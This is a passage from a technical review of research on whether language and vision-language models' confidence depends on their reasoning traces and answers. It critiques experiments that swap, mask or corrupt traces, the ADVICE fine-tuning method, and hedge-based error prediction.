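The first test used four sets of mathematical questions about images. A separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote five alternatives for the description and five for the reasoning in each trace. Yang and colleagues calculated the JSD for every pair of alternatives. The table gives the share of pairs with a JSD of 0.1 or less for the 4B models, with ranges across the question sets.

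| Component replaced | Base 4B | VL-Calibration 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

They conclude that confidence is already largely independent of the trace in the base model, and that calibration training makes it more so.

However, they had instructed the generator to write good alternatives. A new description had to differ from the original but still be consistent with the image, and new reasoning had to take a different approach. Both had to keep the same final answer. Someone who reads two correct proofs of a theorem should be about equally sure of it after either one, so the surprising figure in the table is the 18–23% for the base model's reasoning. In about four pairs out of five, exchanging one supposedly valid argument for another noticeably changed the model's confidence distribution.

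The increase after calibration training is ambiguous for the same reason. The test gives the same result whether the trained model relies less on its trace or is less affected by wording irrelevant to the answer's correctness.

Some of the alternatives were surely flawed, since a 7-billion-parameter model makes mistakes and had to keep the original answer even when it was wrong. When the answer is wrong, all five alternatives argue for it, so a good judge would have low confidence after each of them. Only pairs with one sound and one flawed version of the reasoning could show whether the model can distinguish them, and Yang and colleagues didn't separate those pairs from the rest.

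Another problem with the comparison between the base and calibrated models is that Yang and colleagues averaged the divergences of VL-Calibration's image score and reasoning score, which makes it easier for the calibrated model to look independent of its trace. Suppose a new description changes the image score with a JSD of 0.18 and leaves the reasoning score unchanged, as should happen if the scores are separate. The average is 0.09, which counts as near zero, although a JSD of 0.18 in a base model's single score would not.

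The results are also less pronounced at the larger size. For descriptions, the share of near-zero pairs was 64–73% in the 8B base model and 70–79% after calibration training, so the ranges overlap. In the captions for five other confidence methods, Yang and colleagues write that calibration training reduces trace independence, which contradicts their main text.

The answer row should be interpreted differently, because changing the answer while keeping the trace creates a contradiction, and a good judge should then lose most of its confidence. According to the appendix, each question had five candidate answers, and the comparison covered all ten pairs. If one of the five was the original answer, both answers contradict the trace in six of the ten pairs. A judge that gave almost no confidence to either answer would show near-zero divergence in those pairs, which are 60% of the total. The base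 model's 58–72% is therefore close to what a perfect judge might score.

### Adding one mistake to a sound trace

Yang and colleagues' second test, which they call TGS-pair, avoids most of these problems because one version in each pair is supposed to be worse. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B the image, the question and the correct answer, and had it write a description and reasoning that led to that answer. They then made a flawed version of each component:

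- For the description, Qwen2.5-VL-7B replaced one observation, such as a count, colour or position, with a false one.
- For the reasoning, the same model inserted one arithmetic or logical error but kept the correct final answer.
- For the answer, a fixed rule moved a multiple-choice letter, altered a number or exchanged yes and no.

The resulting collection, TGS-Bench, has 18,295 records for each component, drawn from the same ten sets of visual questions as the masking test. Everything outside the edited component is identical in both versions. The median edit changes 1.6% of the words in a description and 1.3% of the words in the reasoning.

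The score for a component is the average fall in expected confidence when the flawed version replaces the good one. For reasoning, it is

$$\text{TGS-pair}_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\bigl[\mu_i(v, r_{\text{good}}, a) - \mu_i(v, r_{\text{bad}}, a)\bigr]$$

where $v$ is the description, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer. The overall score is the mean for the three components.

| | Base 4B | VL-Calibration 4B | Base 8B | VL-Calibration 8B |
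|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGS-pair | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |
| 95% interval | 0.052 to 0.066 | 0.045 to 0.063 | 0.076 to 0.091 | 0.050 to 0.078 |

Every model's average TGS-pair score was positive on all ten question sets, so the models' confidence does depend on the content they were given. TGS-pair also avoids the cancellation problem of TGS-self, the score from the masking test, because one version in every pair should receive less confidence. It is still disputed whether a fall of five to eight points is too small.

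The evidence that calibration training reduced the score is mixed. On the ten main sets, the difference at 4B could easily be chance. At 8B, the score fell on eight of the ten sets, and a signed-rank test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.03. The score fell most clearly on GQA, a set of questions about photographs that Yang and colleagues tested separately. TGS-pair fell there from 0.11 to 0.05 at 4B and from 0.14 to 0.01 at 8B.

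### How far should confidence fall?

The answer is always correct in the description and reasoning pairs, so it is hard to say what a good score on them would be. If stated confidence means the probability that the answer is right, a model that can solve the problem itself should stay confident after either version. A mistake in the trace matters only to the extent that the model relies on the trace to judge the answer.

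The mistakes may also look harmless, because the later text doesn't follow from them. For example, a geometry trace might contain 3² + 4² = 27 but still correctly give the hypotenuse as 5, so a reader could reasonably take the 27 for a slip.

The model also has to detect the mistake. To check the edits, Yang and colleagues gave another vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, 400 pairs per component, each with its image. It identified the flawed version in 75.5% of pairs for descriptions, 72.0% for reasoning and 72.8% for answers, compared with 50% expected from guessing. If it guessed whenever it didn't detect the mistake, it detected about 51%, 44% and 46% of them. It could also compare both versions, whereas a model rating its confidence is given only one.

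If $d$ is the share of mistakes a model notices, and its confidence falls from $c_0$ to $c_1$ when it notices one, the expected score is

$$\text{TGS-pair} = d\,(c_0 - c_1)$$

A model that detects 25% of the mistakes and lowers its confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 each time would score 0.05, and one that detects 44% would score 0.088 with the same drop. The drop is hypothetical, but it seems reasonable for a local mistake in a trace with a correct conclusion, and it gives scores close to the published averages.

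This defence works less well for VL-Calibration. On the description and reasoning pairs, Yang and colleagues used its separate scores for image reading and reasoning. A false observation makes the image reading less accurate whether or not the answer changes, so the image score should fall sharply whenever the model detects one.

It fails for the answer pairs, where the reasoning leads to one answer and the response then gives another. A model doesn't need to see the image or solve the problem to detect that mismatch. Yet the published averages limit how far confidence can have fallen. If the other two components had no effect, the average fall for a changed answer would be three times the overall score, or 0.18 and 0.25 for the base models and 0.16 and 0.20 after calibration training. Any positive effect of the other components would make it smaller. I think this is the experiment's strongest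 evidence against trusting these models' confidence, and it is easy to miss because Yang and colleagues emphasise that the answer has the largest effect of the three.

The judge's 72.8% on the answer pairs is odd for the same reason. Spotting a changed answer should be easier than spotting one false detail in a description, so the judge may be weak. If so, the mistakes are easier to see than its other two figures suggest.

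Models' failure to detect mistakes may not be the only reason those mistakes have little effect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small text-only models arithmetic problems in several steps and put a wrong result into an earlier step. The later steps they supplied followed from the wrong value, unlike those in TGS-Bench. A linear probe on the models' activations separated corrupted from clean contexts with an AUROC above 0.98. But when asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, the models almost always chose 0 or 10, and their answers were wrong equally often at both.

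The probe learned from labelled examples, so its success doesn't prove that the models used the same information. It also did no better than chance at predicting which of the errors would make the final answer wrong. But its success does show that a model's activations can differ clearly between a sound and a corrupted context while its stated confidence remains useless.

A better version of TGS-pair would ask the evaluated model, in a separate session, which version contains the mistake, and then measure the fall in confidence only on the pairs it got right. If confidence still barely changed, failure to notice the mistake could no longer explain the result. Yang and colleagues would also need a control edit, in which the 7B model changes a few words without adding an error. For edits to the reasoning, the changes in confidence had an absolute correlation of 0.16 to 0.22 with the fluency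 of the edited passage, so part of the score may come from slightly clumsier text.

### Swapping the answer when there is no trace

Yang and colleagues took the idea of comparing confidence distributions from *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025), which tested text-only models that answer without a reasoning trace, so the answer is the only text the model writes before its confidence. *ADVICE* kept the question the same, substituted different answers, and had Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B give a confidence for each.

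For TriviaQA, Seo and colleagues substituted up to 30 answers sampled from the model itself. For LogiQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they used the four options. The JSD values for pairs of answers clustered near zero, with a long tail of larger values. The researchers call this answer-independence, though they show the shares of pairs with a JSD below 0.1 only in plots.

Many of these pairs contain two wrong answers, and a good judge would also respond similarly to both. Seo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. The divergences still clustered near zero, and the models' confidence was usually high for both answers.

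Here there is a clear standard for what the model should do. One of their questions asks which state renewed Mike Tyson's boxing licence in 1998. The correct answer is Nevada, and the model's other samples were Connecticut, Oregon and California. At most one of them can be right, so the confidences should add up to no more than 1:

$$\sum_a C(q, a) \le 1$$

Similar confidence in different answers is a fault only when that confidence is high. A model that has no information about boxing licences may give all four states the same confidence, but no more than 0.25 each. If it gives each state 0.9, the confidences add up to 3.6 and can't all be probabilities of being right.

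Seo and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens and the models' confidence stayed high.

### Training confidence to depend on the answer

The remedy that Seo and colleagues propose, also called ADVICE, is a short round of fine-tuning. They selected TriviaQA questions that the model normally answered correctly and paired each correct answer with a wrong one from its random samples. This gave about 1,000 pairs each for Gemma and Llama. Training then minimised

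$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \max(0,\ 0.6 - \text{JSD}) + \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - (\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}})\bigr) + \bigl|1 - (\mu_{\text{right}} + \mu_{\text{wrong}})\bigr|$$

The language-modelling loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ preserves the model's ability to answer questions. The JSD term pushes the two confidence distributions apart regardless of which answer gets the higher confidence, so the next term rewards higher confidence in the right answer. The last term makes the two confidences add up to 1.

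| Questions | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Gemma ECE | Gemma AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.169 → 0.104 | 0.562 → 0.770 | 0.219 → 0.062 | 0.527 → 0.774 |
| MMLU | 0.269 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.692 | 0.210 → 0.056 | 0.501 → 0.659 |
| LogiQA | 0.538 → 0.230 | 0.505 → 0.579 | 0.391 → 0.119 | 0.509 → 0.578 |
| SciQ | 0.037 → 0.079 | 0.520 → 0.734 | 0.049 → 0.142 | 0.503 → 0.726 |

SciQ is a set of science questions that these models mostly get right. Their ECE on it was excellent before training because they were nearly always both confident and correct, but their AUROC was close to 0.5, so their confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Training improved the AUROC but worsened the ECE.

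After training, confidence also fell when padding replaced the answer, so the method did increase dependence on the answer. Seo and colleagues also conclude that ignoring the answer is the main cause of overconfidence. Their results for ConfTuner cast doubt on that conclusion. ConfTuner trains confidence with a Brier score and doesn't contrast two answers to the same question, yet it reached a lower ECE than ADVICE on TriviaQA for all three trained models, although ADVICE did better on most measures for MMLU and LogiQA. ConfTuner may have increased answer dependence as a side effect, but Seo and colleagues don't report the padding test for it.

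It is also unclear which features of an answer the trained models rely on. In every training pair, the right answer was the model's usual one, and the wrong answer was one it gave only sometimes. A model could therefore do well by rating how typical an answer is of its own output. Typical answers are often right, but this approach would not help with errors the model makes consistently.

### Rewording as the comparison

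A change in confidence after an answer swap can also come from the wording. Kim and Kang (2026) measured this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, again without reasoning traces. They supplied an answer and had each model write only the probability that it was correct.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Two correct forms of the same answer (TriviaQA) | 0.114 higher for the standard form |
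| Correct answer and another model's wrong answer | 0.056 higher for the correct one |
| The model's own wrong answer and another model's wrong answer | 0.044 higher for its own |
| Correct answer to a different question | average confidence of 0.183 |

The last row shows that confidence responds to the answer when it is plainly unsuitable. But for plausible answers, confidence differed about twice as much between two correct forms as between right and wrong answers. The first row comes from TriviaQA alone, so this comparison is rough. The standard form was also much closer to how the models write the answer, which again suggests that familiar text gets higher confidence.

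Apparent authorship also affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. Experimenters therefore have to put the original and the replacement in the same place in the conversation and, ideally, have the same model write both. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports, based on answer substitutions, that the internal components behind inflated confidence respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

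Without a rewording control, a change in confidence shows that the model responds to the text, but not that it responds to the quality of the reasoning or the answer. If both versions are equally sound, as in Yang and colleagues' first test, the experiment measures only robustness to rewording, and a small change is a good result. To show that confidence depends on the quality of the trace, an experiment has to include a version that gives the model less reason to believe the answer, and confidence has to fall more than it does after rewording alone.

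Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of replacement on the same models, but they measured one with JSD and the other as a fall in μ, so the results can't be compared. They could calculate how much μ changes between two valid versions of the reasoning and compare that with the fall after a mistake. If μ typically moved by 0.10 between valid versions, an average fall of 0.05 after a mistake would mean that wording affects a single rating more than soundness does. If it moved by only 0.01, the same fall would be good evidence that the model had responded to the mistake.

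## Masking mentions of the answer within the trace

Replacement experiments change what a trace argues. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith made a narrower edit, masking only the trace's mentions of the answer. They wanted to know why answer-token likelihood predicts correctness less well when a vision-language model reasons first. They studied this likelihood rather than stated confidence.

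### Why a finished trace makes its answer predictable

In one example from Welch and colleagues, a model reasons its way to the answer "vertical garden", although the right answer is "vine". The probability of the words "vertical garden" rises as the trace converges on them, and the final answer only repeats a conclusion the model has already written. They call this implicit answer conditioning, and it raises the likelihood of the answer whether or not the answer is right.

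If $x$ is the image and question and $r$ is a trace, the chance that a reasoning model ends with answer $a$ is

$$P(\text{ends with } a) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model would conclude "vertical garden" in six out of ten traces and "vine" in the other four, and that after each trace it gives that trace's conclusion a probability of 0.99. The model is close to undecided between the two answers, but the answer-token likelihood is 0.99 whichever trace it writes. This likelihood is computed after the trace is written, so it doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty about which trace it will write.

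Sampling ten complete responses and counting how many agree would reveal the split, but averaging their likelihoods would not, because each likelihood is 0.99.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found a similar effect in text-only models. Reasoning before answering made them more confident in the option they chose, and the increase was larger when that option was wrong. This may be partly because confidence in wrong options started lower and had more room to rise.

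### The prediction rejection ratio

Welch and colleagues mainly measured how well confidence ranks answers. Imagine a user who discards answers one at a time, starting with the least confident. If confidence ranks the answers perfectly, all the wrong ones go first. If it is uninformative, the user might as well discard at random. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is the improvement over random discarding as a share of the best possible improvement:

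$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the actual and random error curves}}{\text{area between the perfect and random error curves}}$$

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) explains that a ratio of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means an order no better than random, and a negative value means that wrong answers tend to get more confidence than right ones. The paper's version replaces each discarded answer with a correct one. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the ratio then equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

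*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses a later version of the formula, which takes the average quality of the remaining answers and counts only the first half of the discards, because users can rarely reject more than that. The ratios in *The Cost of Reasoning* don't fit the simple formula, so they evidently come from a variant too.

But the paper also gives accuracy and AUGRC, which is the chance that an answer is both kept and wrong, averaged over all cut-offs. If $e$ is the error rate, then

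$$\text{AUGRC} = e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac12 e^2$$

This lets us convert the results back to AUROC.

### What reasoning did to three kinds of confidence

The table gives PRR for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning and after a prompt to reason step by step. Sequence probability is the product of the answer tokens' probabilities. For self-report, the model is given the image, the question and its answer, and asked whether it is confident. The score is the probability of "yes" rather than "no". Agreement is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

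| Questions | Accuracy | Sequence probability | Self-report | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (pet breeds) | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA (images plus outside knowledge) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level exam) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
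| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Sequence probability predicted correctness less well on all four sets, even where reasoning improved accuracy. Its AUROC fell from about 0.79 to 0.55 on the pet photographs and from 0.67 to 0.61 on MathVista. Agreement improved on three sets but got much worse on the pet photographs, where reasoning did not help the model.

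Part of the loss on MMMU-Pro-Vision may be a rounding problem. Answers there are one token long, so the probability of that token and the entropy of the model's distribution over possible tokens should rank them almost identically. Without reasoning, their PRRs are close (0.450 and 0.479), but with reasoning, the PRR falls to 0.123 for probability and only to 0.376 for entropy. If many probabilities are so close to 1 that they are stored as exactly 1, those answers tie on probability, but their entropies can still differ slightly.

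The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B, trained to reason without being prompted to, had an even lower PRR for sequence probability on three of the four sets, including 0.011 on MathVista. Its self-report also had a lower PRR than the non-reasoning model's on all four sets, including 0.190 against 0.465 on OK-VQA. Reasoning may therefore make self-report less reliable too, though the two models were trained differently.

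### Hiding the answer and rescoring it

Several results point to implicit answer conditioning as the cause. Likelihood was higher when a trace named the answer more often, even among wrong answers. Trace length can't explain the rise, because longer traces were associated with lower likelihood. Welch and colleagues tracked the probability of the final answer through MathVista traces and found that it grew at about the same rate for right and wrong answers. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that uncertainty falls similarly along correct and incorrect traces, although it could predict correctness from the places where the two diverge.

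These are all correlations, since a model may name an answer often because it is already sure of it. To test the effect directly, the researchers took finished traces and replaced every exact occurrence of the predicted answer with "[MASK]". They left the final answer unchanged and recalculated its likelihood given the masked trace. Because the answer is fixed, the test measures a direct effect, and accuracy can't change. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens instead.

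The test included only traces that contained the predicted answer, which left 3,900 cases on OK-VQA. The table gives PRR for three likelihood measures. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability per answer token, and mean token entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are at each answer token.

| Questions | Measure | No reasoning | Reasoning | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
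|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | Sequence probability | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| OK-VQA | Mean token entropy | 0.481 | 0.071 | 0.329 | 0.137 |
| OK-VQA | Perplexity | 0.469 | 0.075 | 0.436 | 0.146 |
| MathVista | Sequence probability | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |
| MathVista | Mean token entropy | 0.526 | 0.075 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| MathVista | Perplexity | 0.513 | 0.100 | 0.184 | −0.050 |

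On OK-VQA, masking mentions of the answer in the trace recovered 94% of the lost PRR for sequence probability, 92% for perplexity and 63% for entropy. Masking random tokens recovered only 16% to 19%. Mentions of the answer therefore account for most of the lost PRR on these questions.

None of the measures returned fully to its no-reasoning PRR, and Welch and colleagues take this as a sign that the trace still implies the answer after masking. The gap for entropy is better evidence of this than the gap for sequence probability, which is too small to be strong evidence. Sequence probability's rank correlation with correctness was 0.378 after masking and 0.375 without reasoning, and its AUROC comes to about 0.71 in both conditions, compared with 0.56 for the unmasked trace. The no-reasoning figures also describe different answers, because the model answered again without a trace.

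Another gap is that the results include only ranking measures. If mentions of the answer inflate its likelihood, masking them should lower the average likelihood, especially for wrong answers. The researchers could report both averages from the data they already have.

### Less recovery in mathematics

On MathVista, masking answer mentions recovered only about a fifth of the lost PRR for sequence probability and perplexity, and two fifths for entropy, although Welch and colleagues describe the results as similar. Random masking markedly lowered PRR, to below zero for two of the three measures. They suggest that random masking disrupts tokens needed for the mathematical reasoning.

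The same problem probably affects the answer mask. On OK-VQA, an answer such as "vertical garden" is easy to find in the trace. On MathVista, the answer may be "5", and a 5 in the trace could also be the length of a side or a step in a sum. Masking every 5 would remove evidence along with the conclusion, so the recovery could be small because the lost evidence offsets part of the benefit.

Reasoning lowered the PRR of sequence probability by 0.213 on MathVista as a whole and by 0.407 in the cases where the trace named the answer. The larger drop is some evidence for implicit answer conditioning, which would produce such a difference, though these cases may differ in other ways too.

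### What the random control can't settle

The control rules out two other explanations, that any placeholder text would restore the ranking or that the model benefits merely from reading fewer words of its trace. It can't show that masking removed the conclusion. If a trace describes plants growing in panels fixed to a wall, the reader can still guess "vertical garden" when the name is masked.

*The Cost of Reasoning* makes this point itself, and a measure from *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) could help to quantify it. That paper calculates how much of the surprise at an answer the trace removes. With $\ell$ as the average log-probability per answer token, the score is

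$$A = \frac{\ell(a \mid x, r) - \ell(a \mid x)}{-\ell(a \mid x)}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. If a one-token answer has probability 0.25 without the trace and 0.5 with the masked trace, the trace has removed one of two bits, and $A$ is 0.5. A high score after masking would show that the trace still points to the answer. It wouldn't show whether the trace gives the conclusion away or just contains good reasons for it, since either would make the answer easier to predict.

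The placeholder also makes the text unnatural, and the random-mask control only partly reproduces this effect. A random mask usually leaves gaps in scattered phrases, while an answer mask can leave a blank after "so the best option is", which resembles a fill-in exercise and may prompt the model to use the image to find the missing word. Masking every mention of a rejected alternative would be a closer control, because it would hide the same kind of words in similar sentences. Researchers could also replace the answer with "that option" instead of a placeholder. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) avoids the placeholder by removing standalone final answers from intermediate text before scoring, though this leaves mentions inside ordinary sentences.

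### Blocking attention between steps

Answer-token likelihood is computed from the answer alone, but researchers also use the probabilities of the whole response to choose among several attempts. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N responses to a question, and the user keeps the one with the highest confidence score. This works well only if the score distinguishes better reasoning from worse.

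In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Hojin Kim and Jaehyung Kim tested whether such scores depend on the logic linking one reasoning step to the next. They sampled ten responses per question from three text-only models, on five sets of mathematics, science and logic questions. They scored each response by its average log-likelihood, entropy and self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token equal probability.

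They then blocked attention between steps, so that the model scored each sentence with the question in view but no earlier sentence. With $T_{<k}$ for the earlier steps and $s_{<l}$ for the earlier tokens of the current step, the change for each token $s_l$ is

$$\log P(s_l \mid x, T_{<k}, s_{<l}) \;\rightarrow\; \log P(s_l \mid x, s_{<l})$$

A stronger version also hid the question $x$. The responses stayed the same, so only which one was chosen could change. If the scores relied on links between steps, the chosen responses should have been right much less often.

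The paper's introduction reports an average loss of less than 1% across the disruptions, but this does not match the later text and the tables. This table shows the average percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Intact | Steps blocked | Question hidden too | Change from blocking, according to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.77 | 49.98 | 49.37 | gain of 0.75 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.02 | 29.70 | 28.36 | loss of 0.36 points |
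| Phi-3.5-mini | 32.35 | 32.11 | 32.06 | loss of 6.9% |

Some of the underlying figures also look wrong. Qwen3-8B gets 36.39% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the main table but about 96% in the appendix. The appendix looks more plausible. It has no matching results for blocked steps, but it does cover a related test in which the researchers shuffled the sentences. After shuffling, selecting by self-certainty lost 0.3 points for Qwen, 2.3 for Llama and 1.3 for Phi. So the general finding that selection still works after these disruptions may well be right, but the exact figures for blocking are not safe to quote as effect sizes.

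### What survives the block

A small loss in accuracy is informative only if the score was helping before the blocking. On MATH-500, blocking lowered Qwen's accuracy from 95.6% to 95.4%, but most of Qwen's responses there must be right, so nearly any choice would do well. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Phi's choices were right only 21.72% of the time before blocking, so there was little accuracy to lose.

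The results don't include the accuracy of choosing among the ten responses at random. In the main table, Qwen's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond falls from 52.02% to 45.45% under blocking. The score has lost more than four fifths of its advantage over random choice if random choice would give 44%, but has kept most of it if random choice would give 30%.

Hojin Kim and Jaehyung Kim conclude that the scores mainly reflect fluency and familiar patterns. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) offers some support, finding that models are on average more certain of the later pieces of a word than of the first. The later pieces are easy to predict, so they raise average certainty regardless of the reasoning.

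But a step can also be predictable because it is correct. A model doesn't need earlier sentences to assign "17 × 3 = 51" a higher probability than "17 × 3 = 54". Blocking leaves this local correctness intact, so the experiment can't show that everything that survives is due to fluency. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) suggests another source, since correct traces had higher self-certainty from their earliest steps, when there was little prior reasoning to read. Part of that difference may come from easy questions, though, and that part doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same question.

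Blocking also hides earlier mentions of the answer, so if Welch and colleagues are right, later mentions no longer get a high probability just for repeating it. That could improve the ranking while the loss of logical links makes it worse, so the net change would look small.

The researchers also proposed a score that subtracts half the blocked score from the ordinary one, to isolate the links between steps. They report an improvement over self-certainty, but in their results table the new score does slightly worse than self-certainty on all five question sets when nothing is disrupted. The practical lesson for choosing among sampled responses is to compare any probability-based score with random choice, and with a majority vote where the answers are short enough to match.

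### Why stated confidence may behave differently

Naming the answer in a trace makes that answer easy to predict, but it doesn't do the same for any particular confidence rating. A model could give a high rating because the trace states a firm conclusion, but that would be a different mechanism and would need its own test.

Welch and colleagues found no systematic inflation in self-report after reasoning, and almost no correlation with how often the trace named the answer. On its own, this is weak evidence about stated confidence, because their self-report prompt included the answer but not the original trace. In the reasoning condition, the model wrote a new explanation of why it was or wasn't confident, then said yes or no. Mentions in the original trace could affect the score only through the answer itself, so a correlation near zero is expected. The score is also a token probability,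 not a number the model states. With reasoning, its expected calibration error for Qwen3-VL-8B rose on the pets dataset and OK-VQA and fell on the other two datasets.

Studies in which models rate their own confidence have found different effects of reasoning on those ratings. Yoon and colleagues found better calibration in reasoning models, while *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning inflates stated confidence. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), models classified texts for safety and hallucinations and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. With false alarms limited to 1%, the stated scores caught 15.5% of the true cases with reasoning and 10% without. Scores based on token probabilities still did better overall, so stated confidence can improve with reasoning and still be the worse measure to use.

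*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread along the trace rather than concentrated at the answer token, which makes stated confidence more useful in practice. However, as the title indicates, stated confidence tracks the model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness.

Nobody in these studies masked the answer in a trace and then asked the model to state its confidence. It would be easy to add this experiment to the existing design and restore the original answer before the model gives its rating. Masking the model's comments on its own certainty would be a closer parallel to implicit answer conditioning. If a trace already contains "I'm fairly confident", a high rating may be as predictable as an answer that already appears in the trace.

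## Cutting around, suppressing and inserting words of doubt

Models also express doubt as they reason, with hedges such as "maybe" and hesitations such as "wait" or "let me recheck". If a trace contains six of these and the model then states a confidence of 9 out of 10, the doubt may have had no influence on the number. A correlation can't show whether it did, because words of doubt may predict errors, and may even accompany low confidence, without affecting the confidence.

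### Words of doubt as predictors of errors

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, reasoned that a doubt matters less if the model goes on to check it. They counted the hedges in a trace, $h$, and the phrases that announce a check, $v$, such as "let me check" or "substitute back", and calculated the hedge-to-verify ratio:

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{h}{v+1}$$

A trace with six hedges scores 6 if it has no checks and 2 if it has two. Models differ in how they express doubt, so the researchers built a separate word list for each model from 90 of its traces, without knowing which answers were right.

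They tested seven reasoning models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average AUROC over the 21 combinations.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.696 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence and trace length | 0.775 |
| Stated confidence and hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.790 |

The ratio separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did, and the two together did significantly better than stated confidence alone. This improvement suggests that the models' stated confidence didn't reflect all the information in their hedges, though it may have reflected some of it. Their lead over stated confidence and trace length is small enough to be chance (p = 0.15), so it is unclear how much of the signal comes from length.

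Traces with no hedges made up 25.4% of the total, and 96.1% of them led to right answers. Pandey and colleagues examined the 54 apparent errors, attributed 46 of them to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions, and raised the figure to 99.4%. But they rechecked only the answers marked wrong, and a faulty key can also mark a wrong answer as right, so 96.1% is the safer figure.

The absence of hedges predicts a right answer much better than a hedge predicts an error. The full method raised accuracy by 9.2 points to 89.7% by declining to answer some questions, which implies accuracy of about 80.5% over all questions. At that accuracy, traces with hedges still led to right answers about 75% of the time.

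The no-hedge rule also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no hedges in 53.3% of its traces, Qwen3 4B in 4.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in only seven traces, four of which led to right answers. Claude, Gemini and xAI's Grok show users a summary of their reasoning instead of the full text, so summarizing may have removed some of their hedges.

Hard questions produce more hedges and more errors, which alone could explain why the two are correlated. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses a regression to control for the model, the question and the length of the trace. On H-ARC, a set of grid puzzles, wrong traces had 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones (p = 0.0007). On another task, the difference was in the same direction but was not significant. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also reports that incorrect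 explanations contain more tentative words and more uses of "I think".

Hedging seems to be a weaker signal of correctness in the answers that users read than in the reasoning trace. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models were not asked to express uncertainty, and 75.3% of their wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging in the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. The comparison with *SELFDOUBT* is loose because the models and questions differ, but hedges that appear in a model's trace may well be missing from its answer.

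### Do the doubts show what the model knows?

*Can You Trust What I Think?* (Xu, 2026) examined individual facts instead of whole answers. Distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters wrote biographies, and another language model then labelled each factual sentence in their traces as speculation, low certainty or high certainty. Facts that a model stated with high certainty in its trace were more likely to appear in the biography. They were also more likely to be true, but only "to some degree" and only in models with at least 8 billion parameters.

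Xu also asked the models to judge single facts from biographies they had written. The models were more easily misled when they saw the whole trace than when they saw the fact alone. A small classifier that Xu trained separately did best when it had both the fact and the matching sentences from the trace. This suggests that the trace contains useful signs of uncertainty that the models use badly, although Xu calls the results preliminary and gives no figures.

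*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) connected words of doubt directly to stated confidence. It measured how much probability a model gives to each word at the start of a new paragraph. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model that Yoon and colleagues ablated, gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.8% in traces with wrong answers and 15.4% in traces with right ones. For "Therefore", the figures were 1.6% and 4.1%.

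The researchers then took the total probability of words associated with right answers, subtracted the total for words associated with wrong ones, and compared the result with stated confidence. The correlation was 0.99 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and between 0.80 and 0.91 for three other models. These are almost certainly correlations between group averages, because the rank correlations reported for two of the models, 0.829 and 0.900, and their significance levels are what six and five data points would give. Hwang and colleagues seem to have averaged the traces at each confidence grade first. Such averages can correlate almost perfectly with confidence even when the words poorly predict the confidence stated after any single trace.

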